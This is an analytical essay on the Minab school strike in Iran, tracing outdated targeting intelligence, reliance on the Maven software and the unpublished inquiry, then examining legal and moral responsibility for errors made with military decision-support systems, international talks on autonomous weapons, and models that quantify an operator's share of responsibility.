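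Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than 10 years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first, leaving fixed sites for later. This order is defensible because a missile launcher can move overnight, but a building's use can also change. The analysts' priorities also did not oblige anyone to strike the sites they had not yet updated.

CNN's account is hard to reconcile with the later one. If alerts about old records existed, it is odd that staff waited in vain for a system to flag them. Straight Arrow News attributes the outdated intelligence to two databases, the older MIDB and its AI-powered successor, MARS. The alerts may have stayed in those databases and not appeared in Maven. A planner who worked only in Maven might then have seen no warning and assumed that someone or something had checked the entry.

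Commanders may also have seen the warnings while the planners below them did not, or one of the accounts may be wrong. Officials at Central Command would look better if the software had failed to warn them, while intelligence staff would look better if those officials had ignored its warnings. To decide between these versions, investigators would have to establish which alerts appeared on whose screen, and when.

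The reporting relies mainly on two sets of unnamed sources, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and articles in several other outlets repeat what CNN's three sources said, and later coverage of over-reliance on AI mostly repeats what Bloomberg's sources said. Neither set of sources has published the alerts or the inquiry's report.

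### The civilian-harm team

The inquiry's officials also pointed to cuts in the teams that try to reduce harm to civilians. These teams map the civilians and civilian buildings around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. The Biden administration had built up this work after an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. Hegseth dismantled most of the teams, and Central Command's shrank from 10 people to one. According to Straight Arrow News, officials later refilled a handful of the posts.

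Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The officials attributed the lack of a review partly to the cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the group in planning, so restoring the posts would not have been enough to get the site reviewed.

They did not know whether a review would have saved the school. A team that relied on the same database might have repeated the mistake. But the team's job includes finding out who lives and works near a target, and the painted playground, the separate entrance and the business listings were all evidence of this. The team would probably have had a better chance of finding the school than another legal review of the same record.

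### Complacency, mistaken belief or command decisions

The public evidence cannot show that any particular person at Central Command was complacent. Nobody has published what the planners looked at, how long they had or what their superiors told them to check. "Relied too much" is also a judgement that investigators made after they knew about the school. Their inquiry would not include a planner who approved 50 correct targets in the same way that week.

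The problem the officials reported is better described as a mistaken belief about what Maven did. A planner who believes that the system compares every record with recent satellite images might see no flag on the Minab entry and move on to a target that has one. If her belief were true, this might be a sensible use of her time. Urging her to be more careful would achieve little, because she thinks a careful check has already taken place. Telling her that Maven makes no such comparison would give her a reason to open the images herself.

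This is close to an omission error, since the lack of an alert led people not to look. Such errors were the hardest to reduce in Skitka's experiments. Her students knew, however, that their aid could fail to alert them to something, while the personnel at Central Command reportedly expected a function that the software's maker says was never its responsibility.

The decisions of senior leaders probably mattered most, if CNN's sources are right about the warnings. Without Maven, the wrong entry would still have been on the target list, and staff had already reviewed the building several times without correcting it. Had planners known that nobody had checked the old records, they would still have had to check them in the time available. If commanders had held back every target with an unresolved warning, and the Minab record was among them, they would not have fired on that site until someone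 had looked again.

The administration wanted to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond, and targets left for later might have given Iranian units time to fire. That was a real reason for haste, but it applies much more strongly to a missile launcher than to a building that had stood in the same place for over a decade. The American crews in the earlier shootdowns had between one and four minutes to decide, whereas Central Command had years to correct the record and at least some days to recheck it.

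Even if so many records were old that the warnings no longer distinguished one target from another, a quick check of every flagged target might still have been feasible. Suppose, for illustration, that 600 of 1,000 targets carried a warning and that a first look at recent images took 10 minutes per target. Checking all 600 would take 100 hours of work, or five hours for 20 analysts. A full review would take longer, but a first look would be enough to find play markings on a supposed naval base. The commanders could also have started with buildings in towns.

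More AI would not necessarily have removed this problem. Commanders determined to strike 1,000 targets on the first day could have set aside 600 accurate warnings from a better system too. The software's speed also makes an order to hit 1,000 targets in a day look feasible to leaders, because preparing a list takes minutes instead of hours. But the time needed to find out whether a building has become a school has not fallen by the same proportion.

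Central Command also had working networks, lawyers and access to the whole intelligence system, and it still did not catch the mistake. A small unit cut off from its headquarters, with a copy of the same database, would have the same wrong entry and fewer ways to discover the error, unless it was near enough to see the school.

### The unpublished inquiry

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. Central Command received the general's findings in April. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months.

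The command that carried out the strike thus controls the findings about it. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that Central Command "locked down" what service members told the investigators, and only a handful of officers could see it. According to CNN's sources, this information could have helped commanders still attacking Iran avoid similar mistakes.

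The same sources said that the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The first two stages were complete within a week. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that both could not happen at once. The official attributed the later delay to the complexity of the case, since the failures went back years. But one of CNN's sources said that both reviews could have proceeded together.

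The government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first suggested that Iran might have fired the missile, and argued that the Tomahawk was a "very generic" weapon sold to other countries. Only a few American allies have it, and Iran does not. In June he said he did not think the United States was to blame, and on 14 July he told Fox News that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. Cooper told Congress that the school was on an active missile base, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's article *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*. Satellite images show a separate, fenced school, so his statement at best describes the surrounding area.

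In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reached the much harsher conclusion that the United States had not done "everything feasible" to check whether the school was a military target, and that this was worse than negligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. It reached the same conclusion about another American strike on the same day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd.

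The mission's findings are not binding, and the law on mistaken strikes is open to dispute on how much a commander must verify. The Defense Department declined to comment. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Other officials have repeated that the United States does not target civilians. That does not address the mission's complaint, which is about verification, and nobody familiar with the inquiry has suggested that the United States meant to hit a school.

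Members of Congress have pressed for the report since the summer. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes one such demand on 13 July. On 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth how a school had ended up on a list of verified targets. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report at least until after the 3 November elections. The investigation was still officially under way.

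The Pentagon appears not to have released the report or announced any disciplinary action by early December 2026. Hegseth faced an impeachment attempt in November. Hindustan Times' *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort in House* reports that the articles of impeachment accused him of, among other things, dismantling the system for limiting civilian casualties, and gave Minab as an example. He called the charges policy disagreements. On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send the articles to a committee, which ended the attempt for that session.

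The annual defence bill could force some disclosure. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report on the strike within 30 days of completion. The Senate's draft is also meant to compel the release of this and other reports on civilian harm. Negotiators had not settled the final bill by early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. London Business News' *‘Shield Trump, abandon Ukraine’*, citing NBC News, reports that senior Republicans wanted to remove a related provision restricting Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon supplied more details about the war.

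Even if the House clause survives, the committee that receives the report would not have to publish it, and the 30 days would begin only when the Pentagon declared the investigation complete. The Democrats won both chambers in November and will control the committees from 3 January 2027. They have promised to investigate Hegseth's Pentagon. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Jack Reed, one of the senators who have pressed for more information about the war, as next in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee.

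## Who answers for an error in law and in ethics

Even if the Pentagon published everything it knows about the Minab strike, people would still disagree about who should answer for it. The moral and legal answers can differ, as in the following hypothetical coalition strike.

A Norwegian rocket-artillery unit has lost contact with its headquarters. Its lieutenant uses an American company's targeting software, which draws on a database that Italy shares with its allies. A four-year-old Italian record lists a warehouse as a drone depot, but the building is now a bakery. The software ranks it first among 30 possible targets and shows a confidence of 93 per cent, but not the age of the record. Nobody is firing at the unit, and a drone camera could show the lieutenant the bakery's delivery vans within a minute. She approves the strike after 40 seconds without opening the camera feed, and the rockets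 kill nine people.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the term "responsibility gap" well known with an article of that title in 2004. He wrote about learning machines in general, and his argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee its behaviour and control it.
2. Some machines go on learning in use, so neither the maker nor the operator can foresee or control everything they do.
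3. Neither the maker nor the operator is therefore responsible for the behaviour that results from this learning.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He added the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He argued that no one can fairly be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, and they could not foresee every choice it would make. The commander sent the weapon out but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully under their commanders' control but are too young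 to bear full responsibility.

Matthias's first premise is probably too strong. A man who lets a dangerous dog run loose in a park cannot foresee whom it will bite, but most people would blame him for the bite. He could foresee the kind of harm, and he could have kept the dog on a lead.

### Replies to the argument

The same reasoning applies to commanders. An officer who deploys a weapon knowing that it sometimes picks the wrong target has chosen to impose that risk on others, as has an officer who orders a barrage knowing that some shells will miss. Sparrow considered this argument and thought it unfair to the commander, because the more freely a machine chooses, the less its choices are the commander's. Its fairness seems to depend on what the commander knew. If the company told the Norwegian army that one label in 20 was wrong, and the army used the software near houses anyway, it accepted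 that risk. But if the true rate was one in five because the enemy had changed its camouflage, the army imposed a much larger risk than it had knowingly accepted.

Others reply that several people can share the responsibility, or that an institution can assign it before anything goes wrong. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that legal scholars sometimes respond to the gap by spreading responsibility across the people who design and use a system. In the bakery case, Italian analysts let a record go out of date, the company's designers left its date off the screen, and the lieutenant did not look at the camera feed. Together these failings caused nine deaths, but each may be too small to deserve severe blame.

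Assigning responsibility in advance would help the families more. Norway could name an officer who must explain every strike made with the software and a ministry that must pay compensation, so the families would know whom to approach. But appointing an officer would not make him morally guilty of an error he had no means of finding.

Another reply is that decision-support systems leave the decision to a person. Sparrow was writing about weapons that choose their own targets, whereas the lieutenant chose the bakery herself. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, find this less reassuring than it sounds because, they argue, software that produces many targets quickly shifts people into approving its output, with little chance to question the intelligence behind it. Bode similarly describes the ability to choose and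 act as "distributed" between people and machines.

Both works rely on general research about automation and do not measure what targeting staff do. They show only that software influences a decision, and that influence does not transfer any responsibility to the software. Still, they identify the real difficulty with decision-support systems, which is that someone nearly always made the decision but may have lacked information that someone else had. The lieutenant decided without knowing how old the record was, and the Italian analysts who could have looked up its age had no part in the decision.

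### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the operator of a complex automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Her main examples were the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, attention focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the controls or the automation had contributed to them. Bode applies the term "moral crumple zone" to military operators who are still identified as the moral decision-makers but have little real influence over the decision.

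The lieutenant is in a similar position. The software's log contains her name and the 40 seconds she took, but not the Italian office that postponed its review or the designer who removed the date to simplify the screen. An investigator who starts with the log will find her first and, if rushed, may not look further.

A moral crumple zone means that responsibility is assigned to the wrong person, whereas a responsibility gap means that there is too little of it. A gap can lead to a crumple zone, because people who cannot find anyone to blame fairly may blame whoever was operating the system. Blaming one party also does not reduce the blame another deserves. The lieutenant may deserve some for ignoring the camera, but the army deserves no less blame because of that if it taught her to work that way.

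Military cases give mixed support to Elish's idea. In the few discussed here, governments protected individuals at least as often as they sacrificed them. The inquiries into the Vincennes and Tornado shootdowns did not lead to lasting punishment of the crews, and the Pentagon appears to have announced none over Minab. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, during NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, fits the idea better. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says the United States reportedly relied on an outdated map. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The dismissed officer was partly to blame because he had used a poor method to locate the intended target, but he was not responsible for the databases that should have contained the embassy's new address.

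### Whether the lieutenant committed a crime

A mistaken strike can violate the law of armed conflict without being a crime. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Norway and Italy but not the United States, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify the target. Just Security says the American military accepts much the same duty under customary law, and that feasibility depends on the time and resources available. Looking at a camera feed for a minute while nobody is shooting seems feasible, so the lieutenant probably breached this duty.

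A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), prohibits "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects", and its general rule requires intent and knowledge. According to Just Security, even gross negligence is not enough. The lieutenant intended to hit a drone depot, so on this view she is not guilty.

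The lawyer Marta Bo gives more weight to a failure to check. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), she agrees that such a failure is not a war crime in itself, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness (consciously accepting a risk). Whether recklessness is enough depends partly on the court. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians in Sarajevo, but ICC judges have generally read their own statute more strictly.

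Bo's inference is persuasive when anyone who looked would have seen a civilian building, but weaker when someone did not look because she trusted the screen. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if the lieutenant had avoided the camera because she suspected it would show civilians.

Automation complacency makes it harder to prove that an operator knew the target was civilian, because she believed the software. But the same unquestioning belief may be evidence that she neglected her duty. For the Minab case, Just Security therefore considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge than a war crime. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either deliberately or through negligence.

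Norwegian law would apply to the lieutenant, and a similar charge under it would depend largely on her orders and training. If the rules required her to consult an independent source before each strike, she broke them. If her instructors had trained her to clear 60 targets an hour, it would be hard to call her negligent for working at that pace.

Woodcock and Dorsey fear that such a pace could change the legal standard. The law compares a commander's conduct with that of a reasonable commander, and if most armies approve targets in 40 seconds, doing so may come to seem reasonable. They stress that the obligation to verify would remain. They are predicting how lawyers will reason, and a court could equally conclude that a widespread practice is unlawful.

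### The commander who was out of contact

A battalion commander can be liable for a strike even if someone else approved it. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can be criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It is enough that the commander "should have known" about the crimes. Just Security describes the required state of mind as knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information, but the statute uses the conscious disregard test for civilian superiors.

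Even this lower threshold may not help a prosecutor, because article 28 applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the lieutenant's honest mistake means that she committed none, her commander cannot be responsible under this rule. The broken radio link is a second obstacle, because a commander who cannot reach a unit can hardly prevent a particular strike.

He may still have to answer for the orders he gave before the link failed. If he had read a report that a third of the shared records were out of date and still allowed isolated units to fire based on a single source, he took that risk knowing more about it than the lieutenant did. Depending on national law, this could amount to dereliction of duty even if nobody committed a war crime.

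Woodcock and Dorsey describe evidence of this kind from the Minab case. A former target analyst said in a documentary that colleagues routinely warned senior staff about records that had gone years without review, although internal rules required a check every three to five years. If his account is accurate, it bears on what leaders should have known. But a criminal court would probably distinguish between knowing that a large database contains many old entries and knowing that one of them is a school.

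### What Norway would owe

The claim against Norway is simpler because it does not require a guilty individual. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Norway could not defend itself by saying the lieutenant was tired or the software misled her.

Norway could still deny that the strike was unlawful. According to Just Security, hitting a civilian object is on its face a violation of the duty to distinguish civilian from military targets, but the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was military as compliance. If Norway did the same, the dispute would turn on whether the lieutenant's belief was reasonable. Failing to verify a target is a separate breach, so her sincerity alone would not clear Norway of responsibility.

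Norway would also have a duty to investigate, which according to Just Security arises from a credible allegation, even without a proven violation. Its investigators would need the history of the Italian record and possibly the company's technical logs, but they could not force Italy to hand over anything. Bo recommends better recording of decisions, such as audit trails that nobody can alter without detection. Allies would find it easier to agree on access to these records before a strike, when none of them knows whose mistake the records will reveal.

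Families would have trouble enforcing a claim. Relatives of people killed in NATO's 1999 bombing of the Serbian state television building sued 17 European states, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected the case, *Banković*, in 2001, ruling that the victims had not been within those states' jurisdiction. Compensation may depend more on diplomacy. The United States maintained that its bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was an accident, but it paid China $28 million for the embassy and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. The bakers' families would have a better chance of payment if their government had similar influence.

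### Italy's data and NATO's role

Lawyers usually assess Italy's part under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Article 16 makes a state responsible for assisting another state's unlawful act if it knew the circumstances of that act and would have broken the law by doing the same itself. Italy meets the second condition, since the same duty to verify binds both countries. But it shared the database for lawful use and did not know the lieutenant would attack a bakery. The commission's commentary also requires the assisting state to intend to facilitate the unlawful act, though lawyers disagree about this requirement.

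Italy's position would be weaker if Norwegian units had already hit three wrong buildings using its records and it had kept supplying those records uncorrected. Awkwardly, the rule rewards a supplier that does not ask how others use its data.

Italy could also be responsible for its own conduct, whatever it knew about Norway's. The Geneva Conventions require states to "ensure respect" for the law as well as obey it, but it is uncertain how much this requires of an ally that only supplies information. The case against Italy is stronger if its officers helped choose the target, because the duty to verify targets applies directly to those who plan an attack. Italy would therefore be in a better legal position if it had only sent a database than if its officers had recommended the warehouse, although the lieutenant might have relied on either one equally.

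NATO itself is harder to hold responsible. The alliance has its own legal personality, but its members provide nearly all the soldiers and remain responsible for them. Under articles that the International Law Commission adopted in 2011, an organisation is responsible for the conduct of troops lent to it if it has effective control over that conduct. A headquarters that had lost contact with the lieutenant can hardly have controlled her decision. A claimant might instead blame NATO for what it did earlier, such as clearing the software for use or managing the shared database.

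No international court would readily hear such a claim. The International Court of Justice decides disputes between states, and NATO is not a state. The families' government would therefore have to bring its claim against Norway and Italy, if both had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Under the 2001 articles, it could claim against each for the full wrong if both were responsible for the same unlawful act. But Norway's failure to check and Italy's failure to update might count as two separate acts, and the government would then have to prove each one.

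### The software company

The families could also sue the company that made the software. They would usually have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the deaths. The missing date is the obvious candidate for the defect, but the company would say that its program displayed an Italian record accurately and that the army had approved the screen.

Either side could use Bo's comments on Maven-style platforms. She writes that planners can choose which data these systems use, and that the systems have functions that flag the data's age. She would treat failing to configure these functions as a breach of the army's duty of precaution. If the Norwegian army had switched off such a warning, it would bear most of the fault. But if the company had sold the software without one, despite knowing that users would mistake old records for current ones, the claim against the company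 would be much stronger.

American courts also give military suppliers considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court barred many claims over design defects when the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed dangers that it knew of but the government did not. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build the Vincennes's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed their claims, partly because it found that neither the government nor the companies owed a duty of care to people American forces fire on in combat, even by mistake.

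Both rulings protect the American government's own purchases and military operations, so they might not cover a program sold to Norway. The families could try a Norwegian court instead, but much of the evidence about the software and the strike would probably be secret. Norway could avoid some of these problems with a contract that requires the company to disclose error rates, keep logs for investigators and pay part of any compensation. These terms would assign responsibility in advance, but they would raise the price, and some companies might refuse them.

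### What the rules say about judgement and automation bias

Governments have also written rules for military AI. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapon systems. NATO adopted six principles of responsible use as part of its AI strategy in 2021. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The directive binds the department, while NATO's principles and the declaration are political commitments without legal force.

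States have been discussing a fourth set of rules in the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's *Rolling text* (2025) contains its provisional draft of 18 December 2025. The table quotes the key wording of all four sets of rules.

| Text | Human judgement | Automation bias or excessive reliance |
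|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | An interface "readily understandable to trained operators" |
| NATO's principles | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Steps to minimise "unintended bias" |
| Political Declaration | "appropriate context-informed judgments" | Training to "mitigate the risk of automation bias" |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 draft | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" |

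The word "appropriate" leaves most of the difficult questions open. These passages specify neither a minimum time per target nor an error rate above which an army must stop using a system. Both a government defending the lieutenant's 40 seconds and a critic faulting her for them could cite any of these passages.

"Unintended bias" in NATO's principle is usually read as skewed results from unrepresentative data, which is a different problem from automation bias. The UN draft covers the two in separate clauses. An army could satisfy the usual reading by improving its data, without ever measuring how often its operators approve wrong recommendations.

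The UN draft is the most detailed of the four on accountability. It says that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and calls on states to provide understandable interfaces, training in a system's limits, and effective procedures for investigating incidents. It also calls on them to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters, including by learning in real time, without human intervention. This would limit the kind of machine that worried Matthias, but even a system that has stopped learning can behave unexpectedly when it encounters something new.

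Even if the draft became binding, it would not apply to the bakery strike, because it covers only autonomous weapons and the lieutenant approved the strike herself. Directive 3000.09 also covers semi-autonomous weapons that cue or rank targets for an operator, but it applies less clearly to separate planning software. NATO's principles and the Political Declaration cover military AI more broadly, so they would apply most clearly to her software, but neither gives the families a legal claim.

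### From the September text to the November conference

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. That day, Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging delegates to keep references to preventing bias and to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch reports that the final version requires human control and judgement but omits predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and references to design and development. It blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. Its list of deletions does not mention bias, which suggests, but does not prove, that the clause on automation bias survived.

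Losing traceability matters most for accountability. If a weapon leaves no record of why it selected a target, investigators may be unable to tell a software fault from bad data or a commander's poor decision. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed traceability among the elements that states must retain.

The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to normal service. A weapon that still treats the bus as military will kill civilians. Under this restriction, an autonomous weapon could not have attacked the warehouse even while it was a drone depot, because a warehouse becomes a military objective only through its use. The restriction would prevent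 many errors caused by old records, but it would also spare some real depots.

Governments read the adopted text differently. According to a machine-generated UN transcript, Turkey, a NATO member, said before the adoption that references to "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control. In that phrase, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

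A second machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records a preparatory meeting the following week. Russia said human control matters but each state should choose what form it takes. Britain welcomed the report and wanted further work to stay within the CCW. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and called for negotiations on a protocol that would bind the states that joined it.

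The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority had initially backed such negotiations. During the final night, "negotiate" became "elaborate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared. The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, who favours a treaty, attributes the result to Russian and American resistance and notes that either country can veto binding rules later. The consensus rule gives every other state in the convention the same power.

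Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports a more hopeful reaction from the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The expert group has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status. The ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity, since 163 of them had called for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October.

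The choice of forum now matters as much as the wording. States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW by majority vote, as Løvold suggests they will have to, but Russia and the United States would probably not join. Staying in the CCW would keep the major military powers involved, but any one of them could block the result. In either forum, the talks concern weapons that act without an operator. Unless states widen that scope, a lieutenant who approves a decision-support system's recommendation will still answer under existing law.

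## Measuring how responsibility is divided between person and machine

Engineers have calculated how much a person's judgement changes what a human-machine team does, and psychologists have asked operators how responsible they feel and observers whom they blame. These questions are easier to answer with numbers than the one a court would ask if it tried the lieutenant in the bakery case, which is what she should have done.

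### The operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to measure causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual contribution to what the team does. They take the uncertainty about the team's action that remains for someone who already knows the machine's information and choices, and divide it by the total uncertainty about the action:

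human share = *H*(action | machine) / *H*(action)

*H* stands for entropy, a measure of how hard it is to predict a result. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss that always lands on heads has zero. The formula is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible result. In Douer and Meyer's military example, the action is to attack an object or leave it alone, and the calculation does not include any deaths that may follow.

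Suppose a sergeant reviews 1,000 objects in drone video. The software recommends attacking 500 and sparing 500. She overrules one recommendation of each kind and accepts the other 998, so she attacks 500 objects. Someone who had not seen the software's advice would have a 50 per cent chance of guessing whether she attacked a given object, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Someone who had seen the advice could predict her decision correctly 99.8 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.021 bits. Her share of the responsibility is the remaining uncertainty divided by the total, or about 2 per cent, although no weapon could fire without her approval.

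| Recommendations of each kind that she overrules | Her share |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |
| All | 0% |

Her share rises quickly at first, because even rare departures from the advice make her noticeably harder to predict. It falls back to zero if she always does the opposite of what the software recommends, since she is then as predictable as if she always obeyed. If she ignored the video and tossed a coin, her share would be 100 per cent.

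The measure therefore shows how independently a person acts from the machine, not how good their judgement is. Suppose the software made only two mistakes in the 1,000 cases and the sergeant caught both. A colleague whose software made 50 mistakes might catch only two. Both have a share of 2 per cent, but only the colleague looks complacent.

The result also depends on which cases an analyst includes. If the unit's log included only the 500 recommendations to attack, of which the sergeant approved 499, the advice would be the same in every case and could not explain why she rejected one, so her share of responsibility would be 100 per cent. An investigator would also need records of the objects the software advised sparing, which a unit has less reason to keep.

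### One strike or a thousand

Douer and Meyer also discuss an alternative measure that gives almost the opposite answer. For a single past event, *N* is the number of other things that would have to change before a person's choice made the difference, and the person's responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1). No attack happens without the sergeant's approval, so *N* is zero and her responsibility is 1, the maximum, even for attacks she approved without looking. If either of two officers could have authorised an attack and both did, each would score one half.

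Douer and Meyer consider this measure unsuitable for designing systems, because a designer needs to know a person's average influence over many uncertain future events. A court usually has to judge a single past event. Douer and Meyer's own measure is poorly suited to that, because a sergeant's average over 1,000 decisions does not show how she made the one that killed somebody.

### What the model implies for weapons

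Douer and Meyer applied their model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. They assumed that the operator knows how good the system is and makes the best possible use of its advice. The operator's share of responsibility then depends mostly on whether the operator or the system is better at telling targets from other objects. If the system's sensitivity (a standard measure of this ability) is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share drops below 20 per cent, and at more than three times it is close to zero. The share is about 40 to 60 per cent when both are equally good, and 60 to 80 per cent when both are equally poor, because the advice then adds little to what the operator can see.

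Differences between the designers' and operator's priorities can raise the operator's share of responsibility, even when the system is much better at identifying targets. Designers may set the system to flag anything that might be a rocket launcher, while the operator is more worried about hitting a farm truck. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, the system had three times the operator's sensitivity. The operator's share was below 10 per cent when the priorities matched, but rose to 40 or 50 per cent when the system's and operator's thresholds for calling something a target differed by a factor of more than ten.

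Because the model ignores time, it gives the operator the same share of responsibility whether they must approve an attack or can only veto it. This limits its use for studying complacency, because an operator who does nothing prevents the attack in the first case and allows it in the second. The model also assumes that the person, the system and the surroundings stay the same, so a change in enemy camouflage would require a new calculation.

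Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a "human in the loop" can be misleading and may expose an operator to unjustified legal liability and self-blame when they contributed very little. The calculation supports the first point, but whether the liability and self-blame are unjustified also depends on why the operator contributed so little.

### Rectangles and coloured lights

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with behaviour. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played a factory inspector who had to reject defective items. The items appeared as rectangles, and the defective ones were usually longer. A red or green light showed a system's verdict on each item. Every student worked with both a weak system, which was right 69 per cent of the time, and a good one, which was right 87 per cent.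 Half the students did a harder version of the task, in which they could judge items unaided about as accurately as the weak system. The other half could do about as well as the good system.

After using each system, students rated statements about their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated whether "a human remains responsible" when aided by that system.

| Student | System | Calculated share | Measured share | Own contribution (1–7) | Another person's responsibility (1–7) |
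|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Weak | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Good | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The model correctly predicted the order of the measured shares, but weak students with the good system had nearly four times the share it calculated. They trusted their own eyes too much, and their extra influence led to more mistakes than if they had obeyed the light.

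A second experiment with 30 students, all weak at the task, produced nearly the same gap, with a calculated student share of 12 per cent and a measured share of 43 per cent. It also tested a system set to catch almost every defect, which gave so many false alarms that only about half of its red lights were correct. The model predicted that students would rely on this system much less, giving them a share of 73 per cent, and their measured share was 85 per cent.

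Across both experiments, the correlation between calculated and measured shares was 0.98. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the correlation is based on six group averages and can be high even when some predictions are far too low. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates the model further, describes itself as a proof of concept limited to simple automation and one type of failure.

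Douer and Meyer conclude that students judged another person's responsibility much as they judged their own, after rescaling both sets of ratings to remove the difference in their levels. Before rescaling, however, weak students with the good system rated their own contribution 2.5 and another person's responsibility 4.3. The questions also differed, since the first set asked how much the student had relied on the light and the last asked whether a human remained responsible. The students may have thought that someone can contribute little to a decision and still be responsible for it.

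Students' ratings of their own contribution also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on their measured share. If soldiers respond the same way, an impressive demonstration of new software could make them feel less responsible before the software has changed any decisions.
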